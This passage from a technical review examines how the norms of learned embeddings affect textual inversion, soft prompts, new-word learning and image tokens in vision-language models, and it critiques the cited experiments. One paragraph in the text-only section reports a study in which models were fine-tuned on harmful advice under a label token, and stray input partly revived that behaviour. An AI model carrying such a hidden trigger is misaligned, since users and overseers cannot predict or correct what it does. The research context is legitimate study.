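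where $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $\epsilon_\theta$ the prediction, $z_t$ the noisy image at noise level $t$, and $c(e)$ the encoder's output for a sentence containing the new embedding $e$. Gradient descent changes only $e$. The text encoder and the image generator stay frozen.

Other work on the method ran into the same problem. *Compositional Inversion for Stable Diffusion Models* (2023) argued that the new embeddings end up outside the usual distribution and don't combine with other concepts, because they interact too little with other words during training. *Descriminative-Generative Custom Tokens for Vision-Language Models* (2025) measured a learned embedding more than 50 times as long as the average embedding of ordinary attribute words, and suggested that such a long vector could cancel the contribution of the context.

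### Why the norm grows

The optimizer's steps are large compared with the embedding. Kim and colleagues trained their textual-inversion baselines with AdamW, which divides each coordinate's gradient by a running estimate of its size, so each coordinate moves by roughly the learning rate however small the gradient is. They multiplied a base learning rate of 0.005 by the batch size of 4, giving 0.02. In a CLIP encoder with 768 entries per token, a full step has a norm of about $0.02 \times \sqrt{768} \approx 0.55$, which is longer than the average embedding in the vocabulary.

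They trained for 500 steps on SDXL, a version of the Stable Diffusion image generator. If the steps pointed in random directions, they would add up to a vector of norm $0.55 \times \sqrt{500} \approx 12$. If they all pointed the same way, the norm would be about 277. One would therefore expect norms somewhat above 20 from mostly random steps with a little consistent drift. AdamW's weight decay, at the common strength of 0.01, would shrink the vector by only about 10 percent over the run.

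The geometry of the loss doesn't pull the vector back either. Once an embedding is very long, its length hardly affects the encoder's output, so the gradient $g$ is almost at right angles to $e$. A step of size $\eta$ against such a gradient gives

$$\|e - \eta g\|^2 = \|e\|^2 + \eta^2\|g\|^2 ,$$

which is always an increase. With plain gradient descent the growth would slow down, because the gradient shrinks in proportion to $1/\|e\|$ in this regime. AdamW's rescaling largely removes that brake.

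A longer vector also turns less at each step. A step of norm 0.55 at right angles to the embedding turns it by 54 degrees if its norm is 0.4, but by only 1.6 degrees if its norm is 20. The growing norm thus acts like a falling learning rate for the direction. While the norm is still small, the first few steps can turn the embedding far from the word it started from. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues found that the learned direction for a cat drifts away from "cat" and "kitten".

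Finally, the loss doesn't penalize a token for being unaffected by the words around it. The training sentences are templates that describe little besides the object, so such a token can still reproduce the photographs well in training. The problem appears only later, when a prompt includes other details. In one example from Kim and colleagues, the prompt describes a painting of the learned dog wearing a Santa hat, but the image shows the dog without the hat or the background details.

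### Lost positions and slower turns

Kim and colleagues ran two experiments to test for the effects inside the encoder that they had derived from its architecture. In the first, the position classifier mentioned earlier became less accurate as they increased the norm of a token's embedding. Its accuracy was close to zero for embeddings from textual inversion and perfect for embeddings trained at the vocabulary's mean norm.

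This is about what the equations predict. By the earlier calculation, position makes up only about 2 percent of the normalized vector's length when the embedding is 50 times longer than usual. CLIP's encoder has 77 positions, so an accuracy near zero is no better than guessing. However, the classifier was trained only on ordinary inputs, and a network that had learned to use a faint signal could still detect position. Retraining the classifier on lengthened tokens would show how much position information disappears. The original test is arguably more relevant to the encoder's own behaviour, since the frozen attention layers have not learned to use a faint signal either.

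The second experiment measures how far the hidden state turns in each block (an attention sublayer plus a feed-forward sublayer). The average was 21.33 degrees for tokens from textual inversion and 33.52 degrees for tokens trained at the mean norm. These averages differ by a factor of only 1.57, even though the textual inversion tokens started out about 50 times as long.

A rough calculation shows how such a small factor can arise. Suppose that each of 12 blocks adds an update of norm 13, at right angles to everything before it. A vector that starts at norm 20 then turns by 21.2 degrees per block on average, and one that starts at 0.4 turns by 30.4 degrees. Both are near the measured values, although the update size of 13 was chosen to fit the first of them. Almost the whole difference comes from the early blocks:

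| Block | Turn from a starting norm of 20 | Turn from a starting norm of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.0° | 88.2° |
| 2 | 28.6° | 45.0° |
| 3 | 25.6° | 35.3° |
| 6 | 20.2° | 24.1° |
| 12 | 15.3° | 16.8° |

By the later blocks, the accumulated updates dominate both hidden states, and the starting norm hardly matters. Averaging over blocks hides this, so measuring each block separately would be a much better test. The two sets of tokens also came from separate training runs, so they differ in direction as well as length. Measuring how far the hidden state turns for the same token before and after rescaling would remove the difference in direction.

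### Shortening a finished token

If a large norm keeps a token from incorporating its context, reducing the norm should restore the missing details. Kim and colleagues tested this by rescaling embeddings to the vocabulary's mean norm after training. They compared the rescaled tokens with the originals and with tokens from their own method, Directional Textual Inversion, which keeps the norm fixed throughout training. They ran the comparison on SDXL and two sizes of SANA 1.5, an image generator that uses the language model Gemma as its text encoder.

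For each object, they generated 160 images from 40 prompts. The image score measures how well the object is preserved, using the cosine similarity between embeddings of the generated and reference pictures from DINOv2, a vision model. The text score measures how well the image matches the prompt, using SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP.

| Token | SDXL image | SDXL text | SANA 1.6B image | SANA 1.6B text | SANA 4.8B image | SANA 4.8B text |
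|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.561 | 0.292 | 0.480 | 0.621 | 0.446 | 0.646 |
| Rescaled after training | 0.243 | 0.466 | 0.253 | 0.655 | 0.287 | 0.548 |
| Trained at a fixed norm | 0.450 | 0.522 | 0.479 | 0.744 | 0.452 | 0.757 |

On SDXL, rescaling closes about three quarters of the text-score gap between the original token and the fixed-norm one, but loses more than half of the image score. On the smaller SANA model the text score barely rises, and on the larger one it falls by 0.098. Kim and colleagues conclude that rescaling noticeably improves text fidelity but harms image similarity. The claim about text fidelity doesn't hold for the larger SANA model, where rescaling made both scores worse.

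Even the improvement on SDXL is ambiguous. The text and image scores tend to trade off, because a generator that fails to reproduce the user's dog can still match the prompt very well by drawing another dog in a Santa hat. A higher text score alongside a much lower image score could mean that the token now combines better with the rest of the prompt, or just that it has less effect on the image.

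The fixed-norm tokens on SANA are better evidence. Their text scores are 0.123 and 0.111 higher than the original tokens', and their image scores are almost the same, so the trade-off can't explain the gain. Gemma uses rotary positions, so lost position information can't explain it either. But the fixed-norm method also uses a different optimizer and pulls the embedding towards an ordinary word, and either could have contributed.

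A rival method gives another reason to doubt that length is the explanation. *Cross Initialization for Face Personalization of Text to Image Models* (2024) starts training from the text encoder's output for a word instead of the word's embedding, and adds a penalty term. It also tracks the norms of the learned embedding and its encoder output over 5,000 training steps. CLIP's encoder ends with a normalization layer, so if the gain is near one, an output with 768 entries has a norm of about 28, and the embedding probably starts out long. In the SDXL comparison by Kim and colleagues, the method scored 0.545 for image and 0.464 for text, matching the rescaled tokens on text and preserving the object far better. If its tokens are still long at the end of training, a long token can follow the prompt reasonably well when its direction suits its length. On SANA the method did much worse, with image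 scores of 0.344 and 0.299 and text scores slightly below those of ordinary textual inversion.

### Why training at a fixed norm gives a different token

An embedding can be written as $e = mv$, with norm $m$ and direction $v$. Textual inversion finds a direction that makes the loss $\mathcal L(mv)$ small at $m \approx 20$. Rescaling keeps that direction but reduces the norm to $m \approx 0.4$, where the loss is a different function of $v$ and the best direction is probably different too.

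In the rough calculation above, twelve updates of norm 13 at right angles add up to a vector of norm 45. An embedding of norm 20 is then 41 percent as long as the final hidden state, so the optimizer can store details of the object in the embedding that reach the image generator almost directly, through the skip connections. After rescaling to norm 0.4, the embedding is less than 1 percent as long as the final hidden state. Any details that depended on this route would be lost, which would explain the large drop in image score. If so, brief further training at the new norm should recover much of the resemblance.

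Directional Textual Inversion avoids the mismatch by never letting the norm change. It fixes $m^*$ at the mean norm of the vocabulary and starts $v$ at the direction of an ordinary word for the object, such as "dog". Each training step then does the following:

1. Compute the gradient of the image loss with respect to $v$ and add $-\kappa\mu$, where $\mu$ is the direction of the ordinary word and $\kappa$ is a small constant. This pulls $v$ gently towards that word.
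2. Remove the part of the result that lies along $v$, which would only change the length, and scale what remains to a unit vector $g'$.
3. Replace $v$ with $(v - \eta g')/\|v - \eta g'\|$.

The pull towards $\mu$ comes from a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart on a sphere of a normal distribution. Because $g'$ always has length one and is at right angles to $v$, every step turns the embedding by the same angle, $\arctan\eta$. Kim and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.02, also scaled with the batch size, which gives an angle of about 4.6 degrees. The first step of ordinary textual inversion could turn the embedding more than ten times as far.

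They varied the parts of this method on SDXL:

| Fixed norm | Pull $\kappa$ | Optimizer | Image | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary mean | 0.0001 | steps on the sphere | 0.450 | 0.522 |
| 5.0 | 0.0001 | steps on the sphere | 0.383 | 0.373 |
| Vocabulary minimum | 0.0001 | steps on the sphere | 0.030 | 0.074 |
| Vocabulary mean | 0 | steps on the sphere | 0.507 | 0.436 |
| Vocabulary mean | 0.0005 | steps on the sphere | 0.278 | 0.688 |
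| Vocabulary mean | 0.0001 | AdamW, rescaled after each step | 0.335 | 0.463 |

The first two rows are the paper's cleanest evidence that the norm itself matters. Both use the same algorithm, and training can adapt the direction to the norm in each. Yet a norm of 5.0, about 12 times the mean, lowers the text score by 0.149 and the image score by 0.067. Since both scores drop, this is not a simple trade-off between them. However, the learning rate and $\kappa$ suit the mean norm and may suit a norm of 5.0 less well.

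The image score is also lower at 5.0, so a token with a larger magnitude doesn't always preserve the object better. The high image score of ordinary textual inversion must therefore come partly from its unrestricted search for a direction.

The method fails completely at the vocabulary's minimum norm. This is expected if the minimum is close to zero, because CLIP's first normalization layer then receives little besides the position vector. The gradient with respect to $v$ is also proportional to $m$, so the images would have almost no influence on training. But a blank token alone should have left the hat and the background in place, and the text score of 0.074 is far below even that of textual inversion. The tiny embedding therefore seems to have disrupted the whole image.

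Without the pull, the fixed-norm token's text score is 0.144 higher than that of the original textual inversion token, and its image score is 0.054 lower. The norm and the optimizer therefore account for more than half of the method's gain in text score on SDXL, and the pull accounts for the rest. A stronger pull raises the text score further but preserves the object less well. With $\kappa = 0.0005$, the image score is close to that of the rescaled tokens (0.278 against 0.243), but the text score is much higher (0.688 against 0.466). Since the two kinds of token have the same length and preserve the object about equally well, the large difference in how well their images follow the prompt must come from the tokens' directions.

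Kim and colleagues found similar evidence when they interpolated between learned tokens for a dog and a teapot. With fixed-norm tokens, the images changed smoothly from one object to the other. With tokens from textual inversion they didn't, even when the researchers normalized both embeddings, moved along the arc between them and rescaled every intermediate vector to the norm of the dog or teapot embedding.

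Small differences in norm are harmless. Rescaling a token learned for a cat to the norm of "cat", instead of the vocabulary mean, made no noticeable difference to the images. There are no published scores for norms between these and 5.0, which is 12 times as large, so the norm at which a token starts to do damage is unknown.

### Soft prompts in CLIP

Textual inversion usually learns a single vector, whereas a soft prompt is a sequence of learned vectors that replaces written instructions. In *Nemesis*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied soft prompts for image classification with CLIP. For each class, such as a breed of dog, the frozen model encodes 16 learned vectors followed by the class name. It then assigns a picture to the class whose encoded text is most similar to the picture.

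They multiplied the vector at one position by 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 or 2, left the other 15 unchanged, and recorded whether accuracy rose, averaging over five training runs. The table shows at how many of the 16 positions accuracy rose. "Shots" is the number of training images per class.

| Dataset | Halved, 1 shot | Halved, 16 shots | Doubled, 1 shot | Doubled, 16 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 14 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
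| Food101 | 14 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| SUN397 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| StanfordCars | 16 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| EuroSAT | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Flowers102 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Halving a vector helped far more often than doubling it, which Fu and colleagues call the Low-Norm Effect. The effect varies a lot between datasets. It is generally weaker with more training data, which suggests overfitting. With one picture per class, training can fit a long vector to accidental features of that picture, and shortening the vector would then reduce the harm.

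Some of the vectors were harmful at any length. On OxfordPets, replacing the vector with zeros raised accuracy at 10 of the 16 positions with one training image per class, and at 6 positions with 16 images. At those positions, the benefit of shortening the vector is weak evidence about what a good length would be. ImageNet with 16 images per class gives clearer evidence that length matters, because zeroing a vector never helped there but halving it helped at 9 positions.

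During training on StanfordCars, the norms rose and then levelled off, at which point test accuracy began to fall. Fu and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the average norm to the training loss. On ImageNet, this raised accuracy by 2.06 percentage points with one image per class, 3.84 with two and 0.38 with 16. The penalty pulls vectors towards zero rather than towards the norm of ordinary tokens, so it tests whether limiting norm growth helps but doesn't test norm matching. Fu and colleagues also observed that a stronger reduction doesn't always give better results. With 16 images per class, penalizing only the positions where shortening had just helped tended to work better than penalizing all of them.

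### New words in text-only models

CLIP adds position vectors, and it is small and old compared with current language models. The closest counterpart of textual inversion in a language model is teaching it a new word. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemma-3-4B in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They used an invented word to request a certain kind of answer, paired these requests with answers that had a property such as flattery or brevity, and trained only the word's embedding. The word then produced that property in answers to new questions.

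They noticed that the new embeddings could become unusually long, and worried about how these would behave in the rest of the model. In a second version, they added the penalty $0.1\,\max(\|e\|-1,\,0)$ to the loss, which discourages norms above 1. Scores show how much of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training answers the new word closes, so 100 percent matches the training data. Both versions below trained on a variety of phrasings:

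| Test request | No penalty | Norm penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The standard phrasing | 94% | 106% |
| One new word, averaged over phrasings | 96% | 105% |
| One new word, negated | 89% | 91% |
| Two new words together | 76% | 54% |
| Two new words, one of them negated | 76% | 89% |
| Average | 86% | 89% |

The average gain is small. On the standard phrasing, nearly all of it comes from one of the five words, which tells the model to use "like" as often as possible. That word's score rose from 62 to 116 percent, while the average for the other four rose from 102 to 103.5 percent.

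More surprisingly, the score fell by 22 points when two learned words had to work together, which is where controlling the norm should help most if long embeddings overwhelm their neighbours. The score rose by 13 points when one of the words was negated, so the results don't consistently show that shorter embeddings combine better. Hewitt and colleagues present the penalty as a modest improvement, and these results don't support a stronger claim.

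Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, replaced the fixed limit of 1 with the median norm of the model's vocabulary embeddings, which suits models whose embeddings have other typical lengths. For a new embedding $v$ and median norm $m$, their penalty is $0.1\,\max(0, \|v\| - m)^2$. In pilot experiments on two Qwen3.5 models, they measured how well the model could tell whether a text showed the behaviour that the new word stood for. Removing the penalty changed the AUC by less than 0.05, where the AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random text with the behaviour above a random one without it.

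Even without the penalty, their training would probably have inflated the embeddings much less than textual inversion does. The learning rate started at 0.001 and fell gradually over 2,000 steps. For an embedding with about 5,000 entries, as in their larger models, random steps of that size add up to a norm of about 2. That is perhaps twice the usual norm in such a model, compared with 50 times in CLIP. So the small effect of the penalty does not show that these models would work with embeddings 50 times the usual norm.

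Africa and Holmes also used norm matching to create a control. They fine-tuned models on harmful advice with the new word as a label, then removed the word so that users couldn't type it. They repeated this with an untrained token that had a random direction and the median norm. In Qwen, typing just the letter "z" brought back part of the harmful behaviour when the label was the random token, but not when it was the trained word. Since both tokens had similar norms, the difference can't be due to norm.

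### Soft prompts in text-only models

Learned inputs to language models can be about as long as ordinary token embeddings or many times longer. *Are All Models Multimodal?* (November 2026) examined speech adapters, small networks that turn recordings into soft prompts for a language model. The adapters' vectors were 1.02 to 1.12 times as long as the average token on Gemma models, and 12.74 to 12.87 times as long on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Part of this difference may arise because Gemma multiplies its token embeddings after the lookup, so a vector of the same absolute length is much shorter relative to Gemma's embeddings than to Qwen's.

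On both models, direction distinguished the soft prompts from text much more reliably than length did. The median cosine similarity between a speech vector and its nearest token was 0.11 to 0.14, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for ordinary tokens and their nearest neighbours. If such a vector behaves oddly, the cause could therefore be its direction, its length or something else, though on Gemma length is an unlikely cause.

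*Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) compared trained soft prompts for six language models with the ordinary tokens they had started from. In five of the models, the median cosine similarity to the starting token was 0.25 to 0.34, a turn of 70 to 75 degrees. In the sixth, GPT-OSS, it was 0.999, a turn of 2.6 degrees. Embedding norms may explain the difference. Some GPT-OSS embeddings have norms above 200, and an optimizer step of a given size turns a long vector much less than a short one. At a norm of 100, for example, a vector has to move about 4.5 to turn 2.6 degrees, a distance several times the norm of a typical Qwen embedding.

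The GPT-OSS soft prompt nonetheless makes the model more likely to continue with words such as "But" and "Check", which it uses to start rechecking a result. Either the small change in the vectors' direction is enough to cause this, or their lengths changed as well. Rescaling each vector to its starting token's norm and rerunning the model would distinguish the two.

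## Matching image tokens to the norm of text

A language model that takes images as input receives hundreds of inserted vectors per image. Like the embeddings learned by textual inversion, these vectors usually have much larger norms than the vocabulary's embeddings. In four open models, the average norm of an image vector is between 6 and 66 times that of a token embedding. Two research groups retrained such models with image vectors whose norms were similar to those of text embeddings, and most test scores rose, typically by a few points. The groups disagree about why, and neither explanation fits all the measurements.

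### From a picture to a row of vectors

The usual vision-language model combines a vision encoder and a language model that were trained separately. The encoder, itself a transformer, cuts the picture into square patches and produces one vector per patch. A projector, often two or three matrices with nonlinear functions between them, maps each vector to the width of the language model's embeddings. The resulting vectors, called image tokens, join the word embeddings in the input sequence. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that many studies test, inserts 576 image tokens per picture.

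Nothing in this arrangement fixes their length. CLIP's encoder learns by comparing pictures with captions using cosine similarity, which ignores length. The projector learns from the language model's prediction loss, which depends little on a vector's length once the vector is long. Li and colleagues measured average norms of 29 to 72 at the output of four common encoders. They also measured image tokens before and after the projector in four complete models:

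| Model | Before the projector | After the projector | Text embeddings | Image-to-text ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 28.71 | 39.96 | 1.08 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3,484.24 | 56.88 | 0.86 | 66 |
| Kimi-VL | 137.93 | 4.78 | 0.85 | 5.6 |
| GLM-4.1V | 47.44 | 4.58 | 0.80 | 5.7 |

All of these projectors except LLaVA's contain a normalization layer, yet their outputs differ in length by a factor of 12. Such a layer doesn't guarantee an ordinary norm, because matrices after it can lengthen the vector again.

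The norms also vary widely around these averages. In LLaVA-1.5 the standard deviation is 45.58, larger than the mean, so a minority of very long vectors must be raising the average, and a median would better describe a typical image token. Some of these long vectors may carry no information about the picture. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) examined tokens whose norm exceeds 75 at the end of CLIP's encoder. The average of these tokens was nearly identical from one picture to the next, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. Removing them from LLaVA-1.5 left its average benchmark score practically unchanged, at 52.8 against 52.7.

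In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to nine pairings of three language models with three vision encoders. They froze both networks and trained only the projector. Image tokens had larger norms than text tokens in every pairing, often by a factor of 10 to 100. The norms depended heavily on the language model, peaking at about 1,000 with OLMo-7B but exceeding 100,000 in some cases with Llama 3 8B and Qwen2-7B. These maxima cover all layers, but with Llama 3 the largest norms occurred at the input. The entries of those largest vectors followed a bell curve, so their norms came from all the coordinates rather than a few extreme ones. If a model stored a vector of norm 100,000 in bfloat16, rounding would erase any update with a norm below about 250 that was spread evenly across the coordinates.

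### How fast image tokens change

A long vector should turn slowly as the layers add their outputs to it. Li and colleagues tested this by measuring the cosine similarity between a token's hidden state after one layer and its hidden state after the next, averaged over all the image tokens in a set of pictures. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) uses the same measure. A similarity of 0.9 corresponds to a turn of 26 degrees, 0.99 to 8 degrees and 0.999 to 2.6 degrees.

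Li and colleagues found that image tokens changed more slowly than text tokens in the models they compared. The difference was large in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, which have larger norm gaps, and smaller in Kimi-VL and the GLM model, which have smaller ones. But these models also differ in their encoders, training data and language models, so the correlation is weak evidence that the norm gap causes the slower change.

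Shukor and Cord (2024) had already reported this slow change in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*. They fed images, video and audio to frozen language models and found that tokens from all three started with larger norms than text tokens and changed much less. Krojer and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each token's hidden state and its input vector. For text tokens, it often fell below 0.4 by layer 4, while for image tokens it often stayed above 0.8 until the middle layers.

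Krojer and colleagues offer an explanation based on earlier processing instead of length. The early layers of a language model add context to each word of a text. An image token arrives after an encoder has already combined information from different patches, so the language model may have less to add. In support, they found that image tokens at the input most resemble the hidden states of text in later layers, often around layers 8 to 16. Fan and colleagues report that image tokens also resemble middle-layer hidden states in norm. On this view, an image token's length is about right for a vector that has already been partly processed.

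The two explanations are hard to tell apart because both predict high similarity between layers. Shortening the image vectors without changing their directions could distinguish them. The slow turning should then disappear if the vectors' length causes it, but persist if it occurs because the layers have little to add.

Measurements of where the change happens are also mixed. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) found that image tokens changed most in the later layers and text tokens in the early ones. That fits an explanation based on norm. The norms of text hidden states grow with depth until they match those of the image tokens, after which updates of the same size should turn both equally. But *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) found that image tokens in the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL families settled in the early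 layers, while text kept changing.

Image and text tokens also differ in direction at the input, and norm matching does not change this. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) trained an adapter for a frozen language model with 743 billion parameters. At the input, the mean image token and the mean text token were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.02. This rose to 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 at the last layer. After subtracting the mean embedding, the cosine similarity between an image token and its closest vocabulary entry was still only 0.059 on average.

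### A normalization layer after the projector

Li and colleagues tested whether the gap harms a model by adding one LayerNorm after the projector. Before its gain, LayerNorm produces a vector of norm $\sqrt D$, where $D$ is the language model's width. They therefore started every entry of the gain at

$$g_{\text{init}} = \frac{T}{\sqrt D},$$

where $T$ is the average norm of the text embeddings, excluding those that are practically zero. Every image token then enters the language model with norm $T$ at the start of training. The formula gives a gain of about 0.020 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.013 for Qwen2.5-7B.

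Such a small gain could starve the vision encoder and projector of training signal. If $\hat x$ is the normalized vector and $y = g\hat x$ the layer's output, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{\hat x}\mathcal L = g\,\nabla_y \mathcal L ,$$

so a gain of 0.013 makes the gradient 75 times smaller on its way back. The remedy, which Li and colleagues call Global Weight Compensation, divides this gradient by the average absolute value of the gain. It changes only the backward pass, so the image tokens keep their short length.

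They trained each language model with the SigLIP vision encoder in three versions. Training had two stages, first on picture captions and then on instructions, with the language model's own weights also changing in the second stage. These are the scores for Llama:

| Benchmark | No added layer | Norm matching | With gradient compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 71.39 | 72.16 | 71.82 |
| MM-Star | 37.72 | 41.19 | 41.24 |
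| POPE | 88.14 | 88.88 | 88.26 |
| SEED-Bench-2 | 42.86 | 47.26 | 45.56 |
| OCRBench | 40.70 | 45.60 | 44.10 |
| ScienceQA | 78.99 | 80.83 | 81.00 |
| AI2D | 60.17 | 63.24 | 61.85 |
| HellaSwag (text only) | 65.96 | 66.01 | 65.99 |
| MMLU (text only) | 45.19 | 53.21 | 51.60 |
| Average | 59.01 | 62.04 | 61.27 |

Norm matching raised all nine scores, and gradient compensation gave back part of the gain. With Qwen, norm matching alone lowered two of the following five scores:

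| Benchmark | No added layer | Norm matching | With gradient compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 76.80 | 75.60 | 77.66 |
| MM-Star | 50.34 | 48.08 | 50.58 |
| POPE | 87.51 | 87.83 | 87.87 |
| SEED-Bench-2 | 56.65 | 59.51 | 58.27 |
| OCRBench | 47.00 | 47.60 | 49.40 |

Across these five tests, Qwen's average rose by 0.06 points without compensation and 1.1 points with it. Llama's rose by 2.9 points without compensation and 2.0 points with it. Li and colleagues used one random seed throughout, so differences of about a point could be due to chance.

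They attribute Qwen's losses to the vanishing gradient, but this explanation has gaps. The starting gains for the two language models differ only by a factor of 1.5, yet Llama did best without the remedy. The chain-rule argument also leaves out how $\nabla_y\mathcal L$ depends on the gain. If the loss depended only on the direction of $y$, it would be the same for every positive $g$, and so would its gradient with respect to $\hat x$. The small gain would then cancel exactly, because a normalization layer passes a larger gradient back to a shorter vector. The length of $y$ does matter through the skip connections, so the gradient can still shrink, but probably by much less than a factor of 75. If the training used AdamW, as is common, the optimizer would also compensate for most of a uniform reduction in the gradient.

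Li and colleagues also trained a version whose added layer started with the standard gain of 1, which gives image tokens a norm of about 55. After the first training stage, its average gain was 0.961, and they concluded that learning had failed to start. With the small starting gain, the average rose from 0.020 to 0.040. This was a larger change relative to the starting value, but in absolute terms the standard gain moved about twice as far (0.039 against 0.020).

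The doubling of the small gain, together with the layer's learned bias, implies image tokens with a norm of about 2.4, more than twice the text average of 1.09. Li and colleagues observed that the similarity between layers also rose during this stage and then levelled off, and they suggest that exactly equal update speeds may not be best. When the norm is learned, it apparently settles near the norm of text but somewhat above it.

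The largest gain, 8 points on MMLU, needs a different explanation from the others, because MMLU questions contain only text and so there are no image tokens at test time whose turning could improve. The added layer must have altered how training changed the language model's weights. Perhaps image tokens with large norms cause larger changes to those weights, which damage knowledge the model already had. Testing the original Llama model in the same way would show how much each version lost during training. Scores on HellaSwag, the other text-only test, barely changed.

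### Shuffled image tokens and spatial questions

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, came to the norm gap while studying why image-reading models recognize objects well but often fail to say which one is on the left. They suspected that the language model ignores the order of the image tokens, so they randomly shuffled LLaVA-1.5's image tokens before passing them to the language model. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 2.74 points on four benchmarks.

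This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the vision encoder has its own position information, and a patch's vector may still contain its place in the picture after shuffling. The benchmarks also seem to require little spatial detail. When Qi and colleagues retrained the model with the 576 image tokens averaged into one, scores fell by at most 8.5 percent.

They then retrained LLaVA-1.5 with RMS normalization of the image tokens, scaled to match the norm of text. Their text embeddings had an average norm of about 0.83, while Li and colleagues give 1.08 for the same model. A third version also used features from intermediate layers of the vision encoder, which keep more local detail. The table shows the change in points from the original model.

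| Benchmark | Shuffled, no retraining | Norm matching | Norm matching and mid-layer features |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | −0.85 | +0.56 | +0.97 |
| POPE | −0.20 | 0.00 | +0.40 |
| GQA | −2.74 | +0.58 | +1.05 |
| CV-Bench 2D | −0.33 | +3.32 | +2.10 |

For a stricter test, Qi and colleagues drew 500 pictures of two to six coloured shapes and wrote 3,000 questions about where the shapes were. Some questions were about absolute position, such as which colour is at the bottom of the picture, and others were about relative position, such as whether the circle is below the square.

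| Objects identified by | Position | Original | Norm matching | Norm matching and mid-layer features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | absolute | 79.6 | 88.0 | 87.8 |
| Colour | relative | 37.0 | 42.4 | 47.2 |
| Shape | absolute | 78.6 | 79.0 | 82.2 |
| Shape | relative | 34.4 | 32.8 | 40.8 |
| Both | absolute | 70.8 | 71.8 | 80.2 |
| Both | relative | 39.4 | 41.8 | 50.6 |
| Overall | | 56.63 | 59.30 | 64.80 |

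Norm matching accounts for 2.67 of the 8.17 points that the full method gained, and the mid-layer features account for the other 5.50. Half of the 2.67 comes from one category, absolute questions about colour. The score fell on relative questions about shape. With about 500 questions per category, sampling error alone is around two points per score, so most of the changes from norm matching are too small to interpret individually.

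The mid-layer features, by contrast, improved every relative category by 5 to 9 points over norm matching alone. They supply spatial information that the final encoder layer may have lost, which would help whether or not the norms matched. Testing mid-layer features without normalization would show whether the two changes depend on each other.

### Do long vectors inflate attention scores?

Qi and colleagues explain the weak use of position through the attention score, which is proportional to the norms of the query and the key. They assume that an image token with $M$ times the norm of a text token produces a key with $M$ times the norm. Its scores would then be much larger than those of text tokens, and training would have to scale them down. Image tokens would end up with little attention, so their attention weights would change little when their positions changed.

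Li and colleagues point out that the assumption is wrong for these models. In a pre-norm model, the first layer computes queries and keys from normalized vectors, so an image token of norm 40 gives almost the same key as one of norm 1 with the same direction. In later layers, the original length can affect a key only by changing the direction of the hidden state.

Image and text tokens can still have keys of different lengths, because the learned gain and the key matrix stretch some directions more than others, and image tokens point in different directions from text tokens. *OScaR* (2026) measured queries, keys and values in several models that take images as input. In some, norms were similar within each kind of token but differed clearly between image and text. Image tokens could therefore receive unusually large or small attention scores, but reducing the norm of their input embeddings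 would not change this in the first layer.

The last step of the argument is wrong for a separate reason. The relative change in each token's weight determines how attention is divided among the image tokens, and it doesn't depend on how much attention the image receives in total. Changing the position of a token with a small attention weight changes that weight only slightly in absolute terms, but a head that gives 5 percent of its attention to a picture can still give nearly all of that 5 percent to the correct corner.

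### Is slow turning harmful?

Li and colleagues' alternative starts from a sound premise, since an update of the same size does turn a long vector less than a short one. They argue that image tokens therefore fail to align with the words that refer to them, so that attention can't pick out the right part of the picture, but this inference is much less certain.

Their proof assumes that each layer turns tokens in random directions. If a layer turns an image token by $\theta_{\text{vis}}$ and a related text token by $\theta_{\text{txt}}$, the expected cosine similarity between them shrinks by the factor

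$$\gamma = \cos\theta_{\text{vis}}\cos\theta_{\text{txt}} .$$

They show that, for a fixed product of the angles' tangents, $\gamma$ is largest when the two angles are equal. But norm matching changes that product, because it shortens the image token, which increases $\theta_{\text{vis}}$, and doesn't change the text token. With LLaVA's norms and an update of size 1 at right angles to each token, the angle is 1.4 degrees for the image token and 42.8 degrees for the text token, and $\gamma$ is 0.73. After matching, both angles are 42.8 degrees and $\gamma$ is 0.54, so in their own model matching the norms makes the similarity fall faster.

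Turning image tokens would matter mainly if trained layers turn them in useful directions, a possibility the proof excludes. Several experiments suggest that many tasks don't need this turning. Fan and colleagues skipped the feed-forward and attention computations among image tokens and found little effect on most standard tasks, though a small group of vision-heavy tasks benefited from those computations. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* replaced image tokens' hidden states with those from earlier layers, which changed the answers much less than the same replacement did for text tokens.

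In the frozen models of Krojer and colleagues, the image tokens with the largest norms had entries about 100 times larger with Llama 3 than with OLMo. On a ten-point scale for caption quality, the Llama 3 models scored 6.79, 6.95 and 4.46 with the three encoders, and the OLMo models scored 6.60, 6.75 and 4.30. There is no sign that the larger scale seriously damaged captions, although the language models differ in other ways and the tokens with the largest norms aren't typical.

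The evidence from attention is contradictory. Li and colleagues predict that a norm gap makes attention diffuse, and their example images show attention moving from the bottom of the picture to the relevant region after norm matching. Qi and colleagues measured the entropy of attention over image tokens, which is higher when attention is more spread out. In the original LLaVA-1.5 it was 0.76 to 0.81 on three datasets. Norm matching raised it to about 0.90, so attention became more diffuse on average, the opposite of the prediction. Adding mid-layer features lowered it to 0.72, and this version had the best spatial scores.

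### The counterexample of Ovis 2.5

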